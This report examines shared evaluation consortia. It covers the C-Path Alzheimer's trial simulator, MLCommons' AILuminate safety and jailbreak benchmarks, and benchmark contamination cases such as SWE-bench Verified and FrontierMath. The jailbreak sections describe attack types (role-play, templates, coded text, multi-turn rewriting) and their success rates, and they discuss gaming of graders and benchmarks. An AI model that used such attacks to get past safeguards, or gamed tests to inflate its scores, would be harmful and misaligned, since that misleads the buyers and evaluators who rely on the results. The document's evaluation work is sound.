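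The team used the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a short test scored out of 30 on which lower scores are worse, to represent initial severity. The EMA asked why it had not used the patient's first ADAS-Cog score. The team answered that companies use the MMSE to decide who can enter a trial, so a designer can test different MMSE limits in the simulator. The two scores are also closely correlated, so the choice probably made little difference.

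**Dropout.** A separate equation sets each simulated patient's chance of leaving the trial, based on time, age and initial MMSE score. The program deletes any scores dated after the patient leaves, since they would be missing in a real trial.

### Two ways a drug can help

A *symptomatic* drug improves patients' scores without slowing the disease. In the model, it shifts the whole curve down, and the patient then declines at the usual rate. A *disease-modifying* drug reduces the slope of the curve, so its benefit grows over time.

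The illustrative scores below continue the example above. The symptomatic drug lowers the logit by 0.15, and the disease-modifying drug halves the slope. For simplicity, the scores exclude placebo effects.

| Time | No drug | Symptomatic drug | Disease-modifying drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 27.0 | 24.6 | 26.0 |
| 18 months | 31.3 | 28.7 | 28.1 |
| 24 months | 33.5 | 30.9 | 29.1 |

For about the first 14 months, the symptomatic drug looks better. At 18 months the two treated patients' scores are less than a point apart, so a trial that measured patients only then could not distinguish the two kinds of drug. The difference becomes clearer afterwards, because the patient on the symptomatic drug worsens about twice as fast as the other.

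The coalition had data on symptomatic drugs, such as donepezil, but none on a drug proven to modify the disease, because no such drug existed. The team and the FDA agreed to model such a drug as slowing the rate of decline, a reasonable assumption that the team could not test with the pooled records. Both regulators also accepted that a company wanting to claim disease modification would need to show a slower decline in scores and biomarker evidence of a change in the underlying disease.

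### Comparing trial designs

The simulator estimates a trial's *power*, the chance that it will detect a drug effect if one exists. The user sets the trial's entry criteria and length, and the drug's assumed effect. The program then creates simulated patients, assigns them at random to drug or placebo, and generates their scores and dropouts. Finally, it runs the statistical test the company plans to use. The coalition repeated this 10,000 times for each design, so if 8,900 of the simulated trials found an effect, the power was 89 percent.

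Romero and colleagues used the simulator to compare two short trials of a symptomatic drug that improves scores by 2.5 points at 24 weeks. In a *parallel* trial, one group takes the drug and another takes a placebo. In a *crossover* trial, each patient takes both, one after the other. The simulated crossover had two six-week treatment periods separated by a three-week break.

| How quickly the drug works | Design | Patients | Power | Error in estimated benefit |
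|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like donepezil | 6-week crossover | 30 per arm | 89% | About −17% |
| Like donepezil | 12-week parallel | 75 per arm | 82% | About −8% |
| Half as fast | 6-week crossover | 30 per arm | 81% | About −27% |
| Half as fast | 12-week parallel | 75 per arm | 79% | About −10% |

The crossover trial needs 60 patients in total, compared with 150 for the parallel trial, because comparing patients with themselves removes much of the random difference between people. However, it underestimates the drug's benefit by more than the parallel trial does.

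Most of this error comes from stopping early. The team assumed that after t weeks a drug has reached t ÷ (t + h) of its maximum effect, where h is the time it takes to reach half. For donepezil h is 1.62 weeks, so the drug reaches 79 percent of its maximum at six weeks and 94 percent at 24 weeks. Measuring at six weeks therefore misses about 16 percent of the 24-week benefit, while measuring at 12 weeks misses only 6 percent.

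The crossover is therefore better for a company that only wants to know whether a drug has an effect, and the parallel trial is better for one that needs to know how large the benefit is. In its submission to the EMA, the coalition assumed a slightly weaker drug and found slightly lower power, 85 percent for the crossover and 77 percent for the parallel trial, but the ranking was the same.

A crossover trial would not suit a disease-modifying drug, because the drug's benefit should last through a three-week break. For these drugs the team simulated a 78-week parallel trial and a 91-week *delayed-start* trial, in which the placebo group switches to the drug after a year. The late starters should catch up if the drug only treats symptoms, but stay behind if it slows the disease.

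With 600 patients per group and a drug that halves the rate of decline, the parallel trial had 89 percent power and the delayed-start trial 72 percent. The delayed-start trial can provide better evidence that the drug modifies the disease, but it has to pass two statistical tests. Neither design could reliably detect a very weak effect. When the drug slowed decline by only 5 percent, the parallel trial's power fell to 17 percent.

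The simulator also exposed optimistic assumptions in ordinary trial planning:

| For a 78-week trial | Some planners assumed | The model estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Decline without the drug | 6 points a year | 4 to 5.5 points a year for a patient with an MMSE score of 21 |
| Spread in patients' changes (standard deviation) | 8 points | 10.5 points |
| Patients who drop out | 25% | 33% |

In the standard formula, the number of patients needed rises with the square of the standard deviation, so the wider spread alone calls for about 70 percent more patients. If patients also decline by 5 points a year instead of 6, a drug that slows decline by a given percentage prevents fewer points of decline, which makes its effect harder to detect. With both corrections, the trial needs about two and a half times as many patients, even before allowing for the extra dropouts. A company that planned its trial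 with the optimistic figures could easily miss a drug that worked.

### What the regulators accepted

In April 2010, the FDA asked the coalition to test the model on data its builders had not seen. The team randomly chose one trial, study 1014, and withheld its 639 patients' scores until the model was finished. All the average results the team checked fell within the range the model predicted with 90 percent probability.

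The model passed by the agreed standard, but the test was not very demanding. The patients worsened by only about 3 points in 78 weeks, which put them near the bottom of the predicted range. When the EMA asked whether the team had carried out any other independent test, the team said it had not. The coalition argued that other trials would give similar results, because it had chosen most of the model's features in advance from earlier research. This makes it less likely that the team had tailored the model to its own data, but testing the model on several more trials would have provided stronger evidence.

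On 12 June 2013 the FDA called the simulator "fit-for-purpose" for helping to design trials in mild to moderate Alzheimer's. The agency used that phrase for quantitative tools and reserved "qualified" for biomarkers and patient-reported scales. Its reviewers had run the model and reproduced the coalition's results. Romero told Alzforum that the simulator was the first tool of its kind to go through formal regulatory review for any disease.

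In its letter, the FDA (2013) attached several conditions. Anyone who builds an interface for the simulator should show users its assumptions, and each company should update those assumptions before using it. The agency also said that simulation results might not be the deciding factor in a trial's design, and that the six-week crossover would really take at least 15 weeks, counting both treatment periods and the break.

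The EMA's committee adopted a draft opinion on 27 June and a final one on 19 September, after a public consultation. It qualified the model for describing cognitive change and helping to design trials in mild and moderate Alzheimer's. The coalition had proposed the model for trials of up to two years. Companies must still run real trials with their own control groups, including placebo groups where appropriate, and the EMA said it would not support using the model to replace them. It also said the model "has no validity" for earlier or more severe stages of the disease.

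Given that restriction, one independent test was probably enough. If the simulator is wrong, a company may run a trial of the wrong size and waste money and patients' time. The error will not lead a regulator to approve a useless drug, because a real trial still has to show that the drug works.

### Who has used it

C-Path made the simulator free, but it was hard to use because its instructions recommend advanced knowledge of both the statistics and the programming language R. *Web-based Software for Real-time Simulation-assisted Trial Design in Alzheimer’s Disease* (2017) describes a web version the developers built later, which ran the calculations on remote servers. But in July 2026, C-Path's *Alzheimer’s Disease Clinical Trial Simulation Tool* listed access to the application as "under construction".

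By January 2022, 140 approved users had accessed the simulator, according to C-Path's *Addressing Critical Unmet Needs through the Critical Path for Alzheimer’s Disease*. That shows interest, but C-Path does not say how many of them changed a trial because of what they found. A graduate student who tried the simulator once would count the same as a company that used it to plan a thousand-patient trial.

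Alzforum's *Computational Modeling* reported in 2015 that most large companies ran simulations on their own models. The shared simulator was probably more useful to small companies and academic groups, or as a common reference when a company discussed a trial design with a regulator.

The evidence that researchers used the pooled data is clearer. Conrado, Denney and colleagues (2014) analysed control-arm records from 4,495 patients in the coalition's database to help design a trial of a new drug. They built their own model from the records rather than simply adopting the coalition's simulator. Lon Schneider's group at the University of Southern California used the database and ADNI to test the popular idea that trials should select patients with APOE4. The group found that this would not make trials more efficient and could make them longer, because fewer patients would qualify.

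C-Path also describes a company that combined results for its experimental anti-amyloid drug with a progression model built from the coalition's data. In 2021 the company used the combination to argue that lowering amyloid was likely to slow cognitive decline. This use of the control arms goes beyond the trial planning that the FDA had endorsed.

### A newer tool for earlier disease

By 2013 companies were already moving towards patients with milder symptoms, whom the simulator did not cover. The coalition, since renamed Critical Path for Alzheimer's Disease, built a second simulator for the stage before dementia. It predicts scores on the Clinical Dementia Rating Sum of Boxes (CDR-SB), an 18-point scale that covers daily activities as well as memory and thinking.

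C-Path's *Alzheimer’s Pre-dementia Clinical Trial Enrichment Tool* describes how users can select patients by the size of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. According to *Public-private partnerships as driving forces in the quest for innovative medicines*, the EMA had already qualified hippocampal volume for choosing trial patients, again using the coalition's work. A company can simulate a trial with and without this requirement to see whether it would allow the company to enrol fewer people.

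The newer simulator has weaker regulatory backing than the first. By early 2021 the EMA had given it a letter of support, a weaker endorsement than qualification, and the FDA was still reviewing it. C-Path offers it free online.

The consortium has also expanded its data. A 2017 update to the first model used data from 4,575 patients in 15 studies, and Burton, Conrado and colleagues said in *Data Sharing and Standardization to Expand a Patient-Level Database* that the team would seek a new endorsement for the updated model. By November 2023 the consortium held more than 100,000 patient records from 73 studies, according to *Critical Path for Alzheimer's Disease (CPAD) Consortium* (Sivakumaran, Priest and colleagues, 2025). Many of these include the biomarkers that the first model lacked.

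### How well the first model fits today's trials

The first model's estimate of natural decline has held up fairly well. Zhang and colleagues found that placebo patients typically worsened by 5.82 points a year, with no significant difference between trials published before and after 2008, so old control arms are still informative about untreated patients. Region matters more than publication date. Patients in East Asian trials declined most slowly and had the largest placebo effect, while most of the coalition's patients came from North America and Western Europe. The simulator does not adjust for region, so it could mislead a company planning a trial in Japan or China.

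A bigger problem is that a company could not rely on the 2013 simulator today to plan a trial of a drug that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Makers of these drugs tested them on different patients and measured different outcomes. The main lecanemab trial enrolled people with mild cognitive impairment or early Alzheimer's and used the CDR-SB as its primary measure, according to *Characterizing Clinical Progression in Cognitively Unimpaired Older Individuals with Brain Amyloid*. The donanemab trial used a scale that combines the ADAS-Cog with a measure of daily activities, with the CDR-SB as a secondary measure, as *The value of timely treatment with anti‐amyloid therapy for Alzheimer's disease* notes.

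It would also select patients by amyloid, which the simulator cannot do. *Progression analysis versus traditional methods to quantify slowing of disease progression* illustrates a more suitable approach. Its simulation uses data from 537 ADNI participants who had mild cognitive impairment and whose scans or spinal fluid showed amyloid.

Even in mild to moderate dementia, the old control arms will become less representative if more patients take amyloid-lowering drugs as standard care. Suppose these drugs reduce the slope in the earlier example by a quarter, and a new drug taken with them halves the remaining slope. The new drug's benefit at 18 months is then 2.4 points instead of 3.2, and the trial would need about 80 percent more patients to detect it. In 2013, the EMA warned that the model would need checking as patients' treatment changed.

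The model's assumption that disease-modifying drugs produce a constant reduction in slope also needs testing. It may poorly describe a drug that takes months to clear amyloid before it has much effect on memory. Researchers can now compare the assumption with real results, but they need records from patients who took the drugs, and those are the records companies have been least willing to share.

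The consortium has made some progress beyond control arms, and the Critical Path Institute now reports "limited treatment-arm data" in its Alzheimer's database. In *Development of model-informed drug development tools for Alzheimer’s Disease*, Karten asked for data from five Eli Lilly studies to build new progression models. Three of them involved semagacestat, a drug Lilly had abandoned after it failed. A company has less to lose by sharing data on a failed drug than on one it still sells, so failed drugs may be the easiest source of more treatment-arm data.

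## Building a shared AI safety benchmark

Drug companies built their Alzheimer's simulator largely from records they already held. The closest AI counterpart is AILuminate, a shared test of whether chatbots give harmful answers, and its makers had to write most of it from scratch. MLCommons, the non-profit that runs AILuminate, had already brought rivals to agree on a test of something easier to measure.

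### From chip speed to chatbot safety

In 2018 engineers and researchers started MLPerf, which measures how fast computer systems train and run standard AI models. Chip makers had been advertising speeds on tasks and settings they chose themselves, while customers wanted figures they could compare. MLPerf gave every maker the same tasks. Companies that submit results can also inspect one another's submissions before publication, and they have a strong incentive to catch competitors breaking the rules.

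After an early round, the organisers raised the quality that some models had to reach before timing stopped, and suspended one test while they prepared a larger dataset, according to MLPerf's *Press Releases*. MLCommons grew out of this group in 2020, with board members from universities and large and small companies.

To test safety, the members first had to agree on what a harmful answer is, whereas a clock can settle most arguments about speed. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a working group that anyone could join, with volunteers leading eight workstreams and settling design questions by consensus. The AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean non-profit, helped develop the test.

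MLCommons released version 1.0 of its LLM safety benchmark on 4 December 2024. As with chips, the argument for a common test was that buyers needed one. MLCommons president Peter Mattson said that companies putting AI into their products had "no standardized way of evaluating product safety", according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024).

MLCommons names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as contributors in *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* or in later lists, but some did more than others. The paper's authors include employees of Google, Meta, NVIDIA, Intel and Qualcomm. None lists Anthropic, Microsoft or OpenAI as an employer, though an OpenAI employee appears in the acknowledgements.

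### What counts as a harmful answer

The working group settled on twelve kinds of hazard:

| Group | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons |
| Non-physical | Non-violent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation, intellectual property |
| Dependent on context | Sexual content, specialised advice |

A written standard for each hazard separates acceptable from unacceptable responses. For instance, a chatbot may describe how police investigate a kidnapping but may not encourage or help plan one. Medical, legal, financial and electoral advice is acceptable if it carries a disclaimer, whether or not it is correct. A company whose product is meant to produce sexual content can leave that category out.

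MLCommons bought the test prompts from three suppliers, which it chose from more than 25 potential suppliers after inviting six to submit full proposals. The three wrote roughly equal shares, and their contracts barred them from licensing the same prompts to anyone else. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks outright for something harmful, and others imitate a user who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.

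MLCommons randomly drew two sets of 12,000 prompts from the resulting pool, with 1,000 prompts per hazard in each set. Developers can use one, the practice set, to find problems in their systems. MLCommons publishes a tenth of it and supplies the rest on request. MLCommons grades systems on the other, the official set, and keeps it confidential so that developers cannot train their models on it.

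Buying prompts meant that AI developers had to contribute less than Merck and Novartis, which had supplied their own rat studies for the kidney markers. An AI company could help write AILuminate's definitions without sharing its own test results or prompts.

### Working out a grade

MLCommons uses a panel of language models to judge each system's 12,000 answers, which are too many for people to read. The panel combines models that MLCommons trained for the task with general models that follow written instructions. Using several models reduces the risk of bias towards products from a judge model's own developer. Three people labelled each response in the training examples, and MLCommons used the majority label. It keeps the panel's membership secret because a developer could otherwise use the same models to filter out answers they would mark as unsafe, and so get a perfect score for a system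 that still gives some unsafe answers.

A system's score is the percentage of its responses that the panel judges to be violations. MLCommons divides that percentage by the score of a *reference system*. To set the reference score, it takes the two best-performing open-weight models (those that anyone can download) with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their two scores. At least two small models therefore always earn a Good or better.

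The cut-offs in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a later test that uses the same scale, imply a reference score of about 15.4 percent. With that reference, the grades work out as follows:

| Grade | Score ÷ reference score | Share of responses in violation |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Not used | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | 0.5 or less | Up to 7.7% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 | 7.7% to 23.1% |
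| Fair | 1.5 to just under 3 | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | 3 or more | 46.3% or more |

Suppose a chatbot answers 1,200 prompts and the panel finds 120 violations. Its score is 10 percent. Dividing 10 by 15.4 gives a ratio of about 0.65, which earns a Good. If the same chatbot produced 360 violations when users tried to trick it, its score would be 30 percent, the ratio would be about 1.95, and the grade would fall to Fair.

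The grade "Good" could mislead a buyer, because a system can earn it even if the panel objects to more than one answer in five. The grade shows how a chatbot compares with the best small open models of its day, which is useful for choosing between products but is little help in judging whether any of them is safe enough for a particular job.

No system earned an Excellent in version 1.0 of the benchmark. A September 2025 copy of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a Very Good and GPT-4o a Good. Gemma 2 9B, a small model that anyone can download, also earned a Very Good.

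### Testing the same systems under attack

Real attackers use *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. In October 2025 MLCommons released a draft benchmark, version 0.5, that measures how much worse a system does against them. Testers give the system a plain harmful request, then the same request disguised by a known technique, such as role-play or a code. The *resilience gap* is the drop in the percentage of acceptable responses from the plain requests to the disguised ones.

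Under attack, 29 of 39 text systems fell by one grade and six fell by two, and none earned better than a Good. The average share of acceptable responses fell by 19.81 percentage points for the text systems and by 25.27 points for five systems that also accept images, according to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*. MLCommons did not name the systems, following its policy for benchmarks still in development.

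Testers had no agreed way to choose which attacks to include. One organisation might test mainly role-play attacks and another mainly attacks written in code, and neither could show an auditor that it had covered the full range of attacks. In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) published a taxonomy that sorts attacks by how they work and assigns each one to a single category. The taxonomy was groundwork for the next release and contained no new scores.

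MLCommons had planned that release for the first quarter of 2026, with public leaderboards and more kinds of media. It came out in October and covers text only. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards. It left out specialised advice because someone using a jailbreak is unlikely to care about a missing disclaimer.

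Violations rose from 11.08 percent of responses to 18.65 percent under attack, a gap of 7.57 points. Maple and colleagues warn against reading this gap as progress since the draft, because they changed the systems, requests, attacks and grading panel. The gap was concentrated in the three smallest systems, which averaged about 21 points, implying that the five larger ones averaged roughly zero. Three of those five had lower violation rates under attack than on plain requests. They may have detected the attacks, or failed to interpret the disguised requests and so given harmless answers.

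Attacks increased violations most in the categories where systems had been safest. Violations rose from 1.56 to 16.67 percent for violent crimes and from 3.65 to 17.85 percent for indiscriminate weapons. Role-play and ready-made templates were the most effective attacks, producing violations in 35.7 percent of responses, while coded text and unusual characters were much less effective.

### How far to trust the grading panel

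Ghosh and colleagues found that mistakes by the grading panel were the largest source of error they observed in the original benchmark. These mistakes are large enough that a system's plausible range can span more than one grade. They tuned the panel to miss few harmful answers, which makes it more likely to flag harmless ones. Comparing each system with a reference removes part of this bias, because the same panel judges both.

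Measured error rates are available for the jailbreak tests:

| Release | Harmful responses passed as safe | Safe responses flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Version 0.5 (2025) | 17.1% | 29.7% |
| Version 1.0 (2026) | 16.4% | 37.9% |

MLCommons itself describes the 2025 rates as not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions. The 2026 rates are no better overall.

The panel's false alarm rate cannot be 37.9 percent across the whole benchmark. If it were, a flawless system would appear to violate the standard 37.9 percent of the time, but the average violation rate under attack was 18.65 percent. The panel must therefore have a lower false alarm rate on the benchmark's own responses than on the 859 responses that Maple and colleagues used to check it. This may be because many of the benchmark's responses are plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The published figures do not show how much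 lower the rate is, so nobody can tell how many of the reported violations were genuine.

Those error rates also rely on limited human labelling. Nine reviewers judged the first 40 responses and agreed well on which were violations (reliability 0.88), but a single reviewer labelled the other 819. The second pathologist in the kidney project showed that one reader's judgement, even when careful, is a weak reference standard. Maple and colleagues plan a larger set of labels for version 1.1, with a process for settling disagreements.

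### Whose models take the test

All eight systems in the October 2026 release are open-weight. They include OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, two of Google's Gemma models, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 from Chinese developers. The release does not include any Anthropic model or the flagship models from OpenAI and Google.

Maple and colleagues give two reasons for leaving closed models out. MLCommons can control what happens to its prompts when it tests open-weight models, and a closed model's terms of service may forbid attacks on it. They intend to add closed systems later. The reasons are fair, but MLCommons graded closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the original 2024 benchmark, so the newest test covers less of what those companies sell.

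MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that 109 models have been benchmarked across the AILuminate family. MLCommons has also added French and Chinese versions of the safety test. How much developers use these benchmarks is less clear. Almost all leading frontier developers report results on capability benchmarks, but reporting on responsible-AI benchmarks "remains sparse", according to Stanford HAI (2026).

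### Objections to the benchmark

Both the safety and the jailbreak tests give a system one prompt and judge one reply, but a determined user would keep trying. Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared single prompts with longer conversations. In the longer conversations, the attack success rate rose from 2.74 to 24.68 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 18.10 to 73.35 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Attacks on some other models succeeded less often in conversation, so a buyer cannot apply a standard correction to a single-prompt score.

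MLCommons' own project provides similar evidence. PRISM Eval, a company that helped with AILuminate, built a tool that rewrites a prompt after each failure. In preliminary tests, the tool's success rate rose from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five steps. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that testing only single exchanges is a limitation, but say it allows a more precise assessment of immediate risks. They leave conversations to future versions. An MLCommons group is also developing a reliability standard for agents, which can use tools and act over many steps, but the current jailbreak test excludes them.

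Systems may also do so well that the test no longer separates them. In the 2026 release, the 1.56 percent violation rate for plain requests about violent crime amounts to 3 responses out of 192. MLCommons addresses this by grading against a reference score that falls as small open models improve, so every other system has to improve to keep its grade. It also set the threshold for Excellent well beyond what any current system achieved.

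That works only if the grading panel improves too. If the reference score fell to 2 percent, a system with 1 percent violations would earn a Very Good and one with 3 percent a Fair. False alarms could easily produce that difference. Even a flawless system cannot earn an Excellent unless the panel wrongly flags no more than one safe answer in a thousand.

Critics can also object that companies are helping to write a test of their own products. Sponsors of version 1.0 could choose to have their systems included, and employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA co-wrote the 2026 jailbreak paper. MLCommons guards against this mainly by having outside suppliers write the prompts and by keeping the official set from developers. It can permanently ban a system from the benchmark if the developer breaks the rules, for example by training the system to refuse whole topics because they are in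 the test.

These safeguards reduce members' opportunity to cheat more than their influence over what the test covers. A member that wanted an easier benchmark could argue for narrower definitions in the working group, and an outsider would have trouble telling that from an honest disagreement. In MLPerf, rivals can check a suspicious result themselves. AILuminate's confidential prompts and panel make this much harder. However, authorised auditors can examine the jailbreak evidence, and one member organisation has already reviewed the attacks.

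### Everyday harms and catastrophic ones

Only one of the twelve hazards, indiscriminate weapons, is mainly about mass casualties. Hacking is one example under non-violent crimes, and loss of human control over AI is not on the list. MLCommons designed the original test for general-purpose, low-risk chat. Maple and colleagues defend the breadth by pointing out that tests limited to weapons and hacking miss hazards such as hate and self-harm, which come up in ordinary chatbot use.

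AILuminate shows that rival AI developers will write a common product test for hazards that all their products share, at least when someone else supplies the questions and the members don't have to reveal unreleased models. Every developer suffers if the public comes to think that chatbots coach people in self-harm, and none wins many customers by defining a hazard such as defamation better than its rivals do.

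A test of dangerous capabilities would demand more from developers than AILuminate does. AILuminate's weapons standard covers whether a chatbot's answer would enable or encourage someone to make a weapon. To measure how much a model could help a skilled person build a working one, testers would need specialists to write and grade the tasks, as well as the developers' best elicitation methods. They would also want to test the model before release. Developers guard their elicitation methods and unreleased models most closely, and AILuminate never required them to share either.

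The results would also be harder to publish. Maple and colleagues expect to release weapons results only as averages across all the systems in a benchmark, because individual scores could show an attacker which model to use. A buyer can compare named chatbots by overall grade, but only people whom MLCommons trusts with the details would be able to compare them on weapons, the most dangerous hazard on the list.

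## Keeping test questions secret and dangerous content contained

An AI consortium has to keep its test questions away from developers, including its own members. Once a model has trained on a question, a correct answer may show only that the model has seen it before. Researchers call this problem contamination, meaning that the model's training data contains test items or close copies of them. Patient records stay just as accurate and useful after rival companies read them, so C-Path can lend the same Alzheimer's records to a hundred research teams. An AI consortium also has to keep some questions away from nearly everyone, because they could help a reader do harm.

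### How questions get into training data

Developers train models on enormous collections of web pages. People soon copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), so a developer that excludes the original page may still train on the copies. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists other sources of contamination, such as blog posts and teaching materials that work through the answers, and developers who include test items on purpose to get a higher score. In 2025, critics suspected Meta of training Llama 4 on test data, which Meta disputed, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

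A developer can find exact copies of test questions by searching its training data for long strings of words from the test. That search misses paraphrases, translations and new problems with the same solution. Training on many tasks of the same type can also raise a score, because the model learns the patterns of one test without getting much better at the skill the test is meant to measure.

Evaluators can also leak questions by testing a model. Many models run only on their developer's servers, so anyone testing them has to send the questions there, as *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) points out. The developer could keep the logs and train on them later. A contract can forbid this, but the evaluator has no easy way to check whether the developer complies.

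*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes cases in which a model can get the answers to a test even though the questions never leaked. If someone builds a secret medical test from published case reports, a model trained on those reports has already learned the answers. A model with web access may also look up an answer during the test.

### Why one score cannot reveal a leak

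Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and a model can really solve 60 percent of them. Then 50 of the questions leak, and the model answers all 50 from memory. It still gets 60 percent of the other 450, or 270, so its score is

(270 + 50) ÷ 500 = 64%

The standard error measures how much a score would vary by luck if the evaluator drew a different 500 questions of the same kind. Here it is

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 500) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

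The leak therefore adds about 1.8 standard errors. Statisticians usually want about two before they rule out luck, so a score of 64 percent would not look suspicious even to someone who knew the true figure was 60. In practice, an evaluator would not know the true figure and would have to estimate it from a second set of clean questions. Detecting a 4-point gap would then take more than 1,100 questions in each set.

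Anyone who knew which 50 questions had leaked would see the problem, because the model would score 100 percent on those and 60 percent on the rest. But usually only the developer can search the training data for leaked questions.

The example assumes that the model remembers every leaked answer. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured what happens when recall is imperfect. Singh wrote 2,048 sets of database and programming tasks, each with four possible answers, and made the right answer depend on a private fact that no model could infer from the task. Singh then trained pairs of copies of two open models, gave each copy the facts for half the tasks, and compared the two copies on the same task.

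A copy that had not seen the fact could only guess, and got about 25 percent right. Copies that had seen it scored 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points higher, depending on the model and the type of task. Rewording the tasks changed this gain little. Singh repeated each training record 32 times and then ran the trained add-ons at less than half strength, so these figures can't be used to correct the scores of commercial models. They do show that an evaluator cannot undo a leak by rephrasing the questions.

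### Benchmarks that stopped working

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks taken from open-source projects, and developers routinely quoted their scores on it when they released a model. OpenAI, which had helped create it, stopped reporting its scores in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. A judge model then checked the three models' responses for details they could have learned only in training.

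All three companies' models reproduced the original programmer's fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. This proves contamination at all three companies, but OpenAI does not report what share of the 500 tasks the models could recall, so its experiment does not show how much contamination raised their scores.

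Many of the tasks were also defective. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. At least six engineers reviewed each task. One task's tests rejected any solution that did not use a function name the instructions never mentioned. The flawed tasks make up about 16 percent of the whole benchmark, so a model with no inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84 percent, and the best published score was already 80.9 percent.

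OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but retracted that advice in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

Outsiders can rarely search a frontier model's training data, but the makers of Olmo 3 publish theirs. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data and a 1 percent sample of the web text and other material used earlier. They looked for examples that were worded differently from a test problem but would still teach a model to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76 percent of the problems in a harder set from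 the programming site CodeForces. The best standard filter removed only 6.5 percent of these examples.

Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 points both on that half and on the half the model had not seen. It barely changed on a related test, although Olmo 3 scored close to chance on that one. When they mixed in rewritten questions at the rate they had estimated for real training data, about 4 in 10,000, accuracy on unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points.

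The last figure is an estimate of what could happen, since the team found no natural copies of MuSR questions in the data it searched. Still, comparing scores on public and secret questions may miss contamination, because both scores can rise together.

Older public tests are more compromised. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, on the programming benchmark HumanEval. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved the problem it was given and then wrote out the next few test problems in order. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1 percent of the test and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base reproduced 6.7 percent, counting only problems whose question and reference answer both matched completely.

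### Who could see the FrontierMath problems

A company may have access to a test that is hidden from the public, even if its own models take that test. The research group Epoch AI built FrontierMath from unpublished math problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. When OpenAI announced its o3 model, it highlighted a score of 25.2 percent, against a previous best of 2.0 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Around the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

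Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the solutions to all but a planned set of 50. Epoch could test any company's models but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It had also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly as the sponsor. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about these arrangements, and Epoch admitted that it should have told them more.

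The dispute began with a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch replied that it had a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the problems. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke the agreement, but a rival could not check. A company can also benefit from seeing a test without training on it, for instance by choosing the version of a model that scores best on it.

Epoch has since compared scores on the problems whose solutions OpenAI holds with scores on the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives these results for GPT-5.4 Pro:

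| Problems | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch holds the solutions back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 (290 problems) | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4, the hardest (48 problems) | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Neither difference is statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, also did better on Tier 4's held-out problems, solving 10 of 20, compared with 5 of the other 28. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes this as no evidence of overfitting.

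The results are reassuring about OpenAI, but the check is weak. Tiers 1–3 have only 53 held-out problems, so a gap of less than about 15 points could not be distinguished from chance. In Tier 4, scores were higher on the held-out problems, which suggests that those problems may be easier. That could hide a modest advantage on the others.

A consortium could avoid most of this trouble at little expense. Members should pay for a test without owning it or seeing the answers, and they should promise in writing not to train on the questions. Before question writers start, the consortium should tell them who will see their work. C-Path makes researchers sign a contract before they open a patient's record, and a consortium should be at least as careful with a test that will rank competing companies.

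### What each safeguard protects and costs

| Safeguard | What it protects against | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out set | Copies of the questions in training data | Outsiders cannot check the questions or repeat the test |
| Marker string | Accidental training on pages that carry the marker | Developers have to filter for it, and copies may lose it |
| Fresh questions | Anything the model learned before the questions existed | Constant writing, and versions may differ in difficulty |
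| Third party that runs the test | Developers seeing the answers or choosing favourable settings | Running costs, and the tester may get less out of the model |
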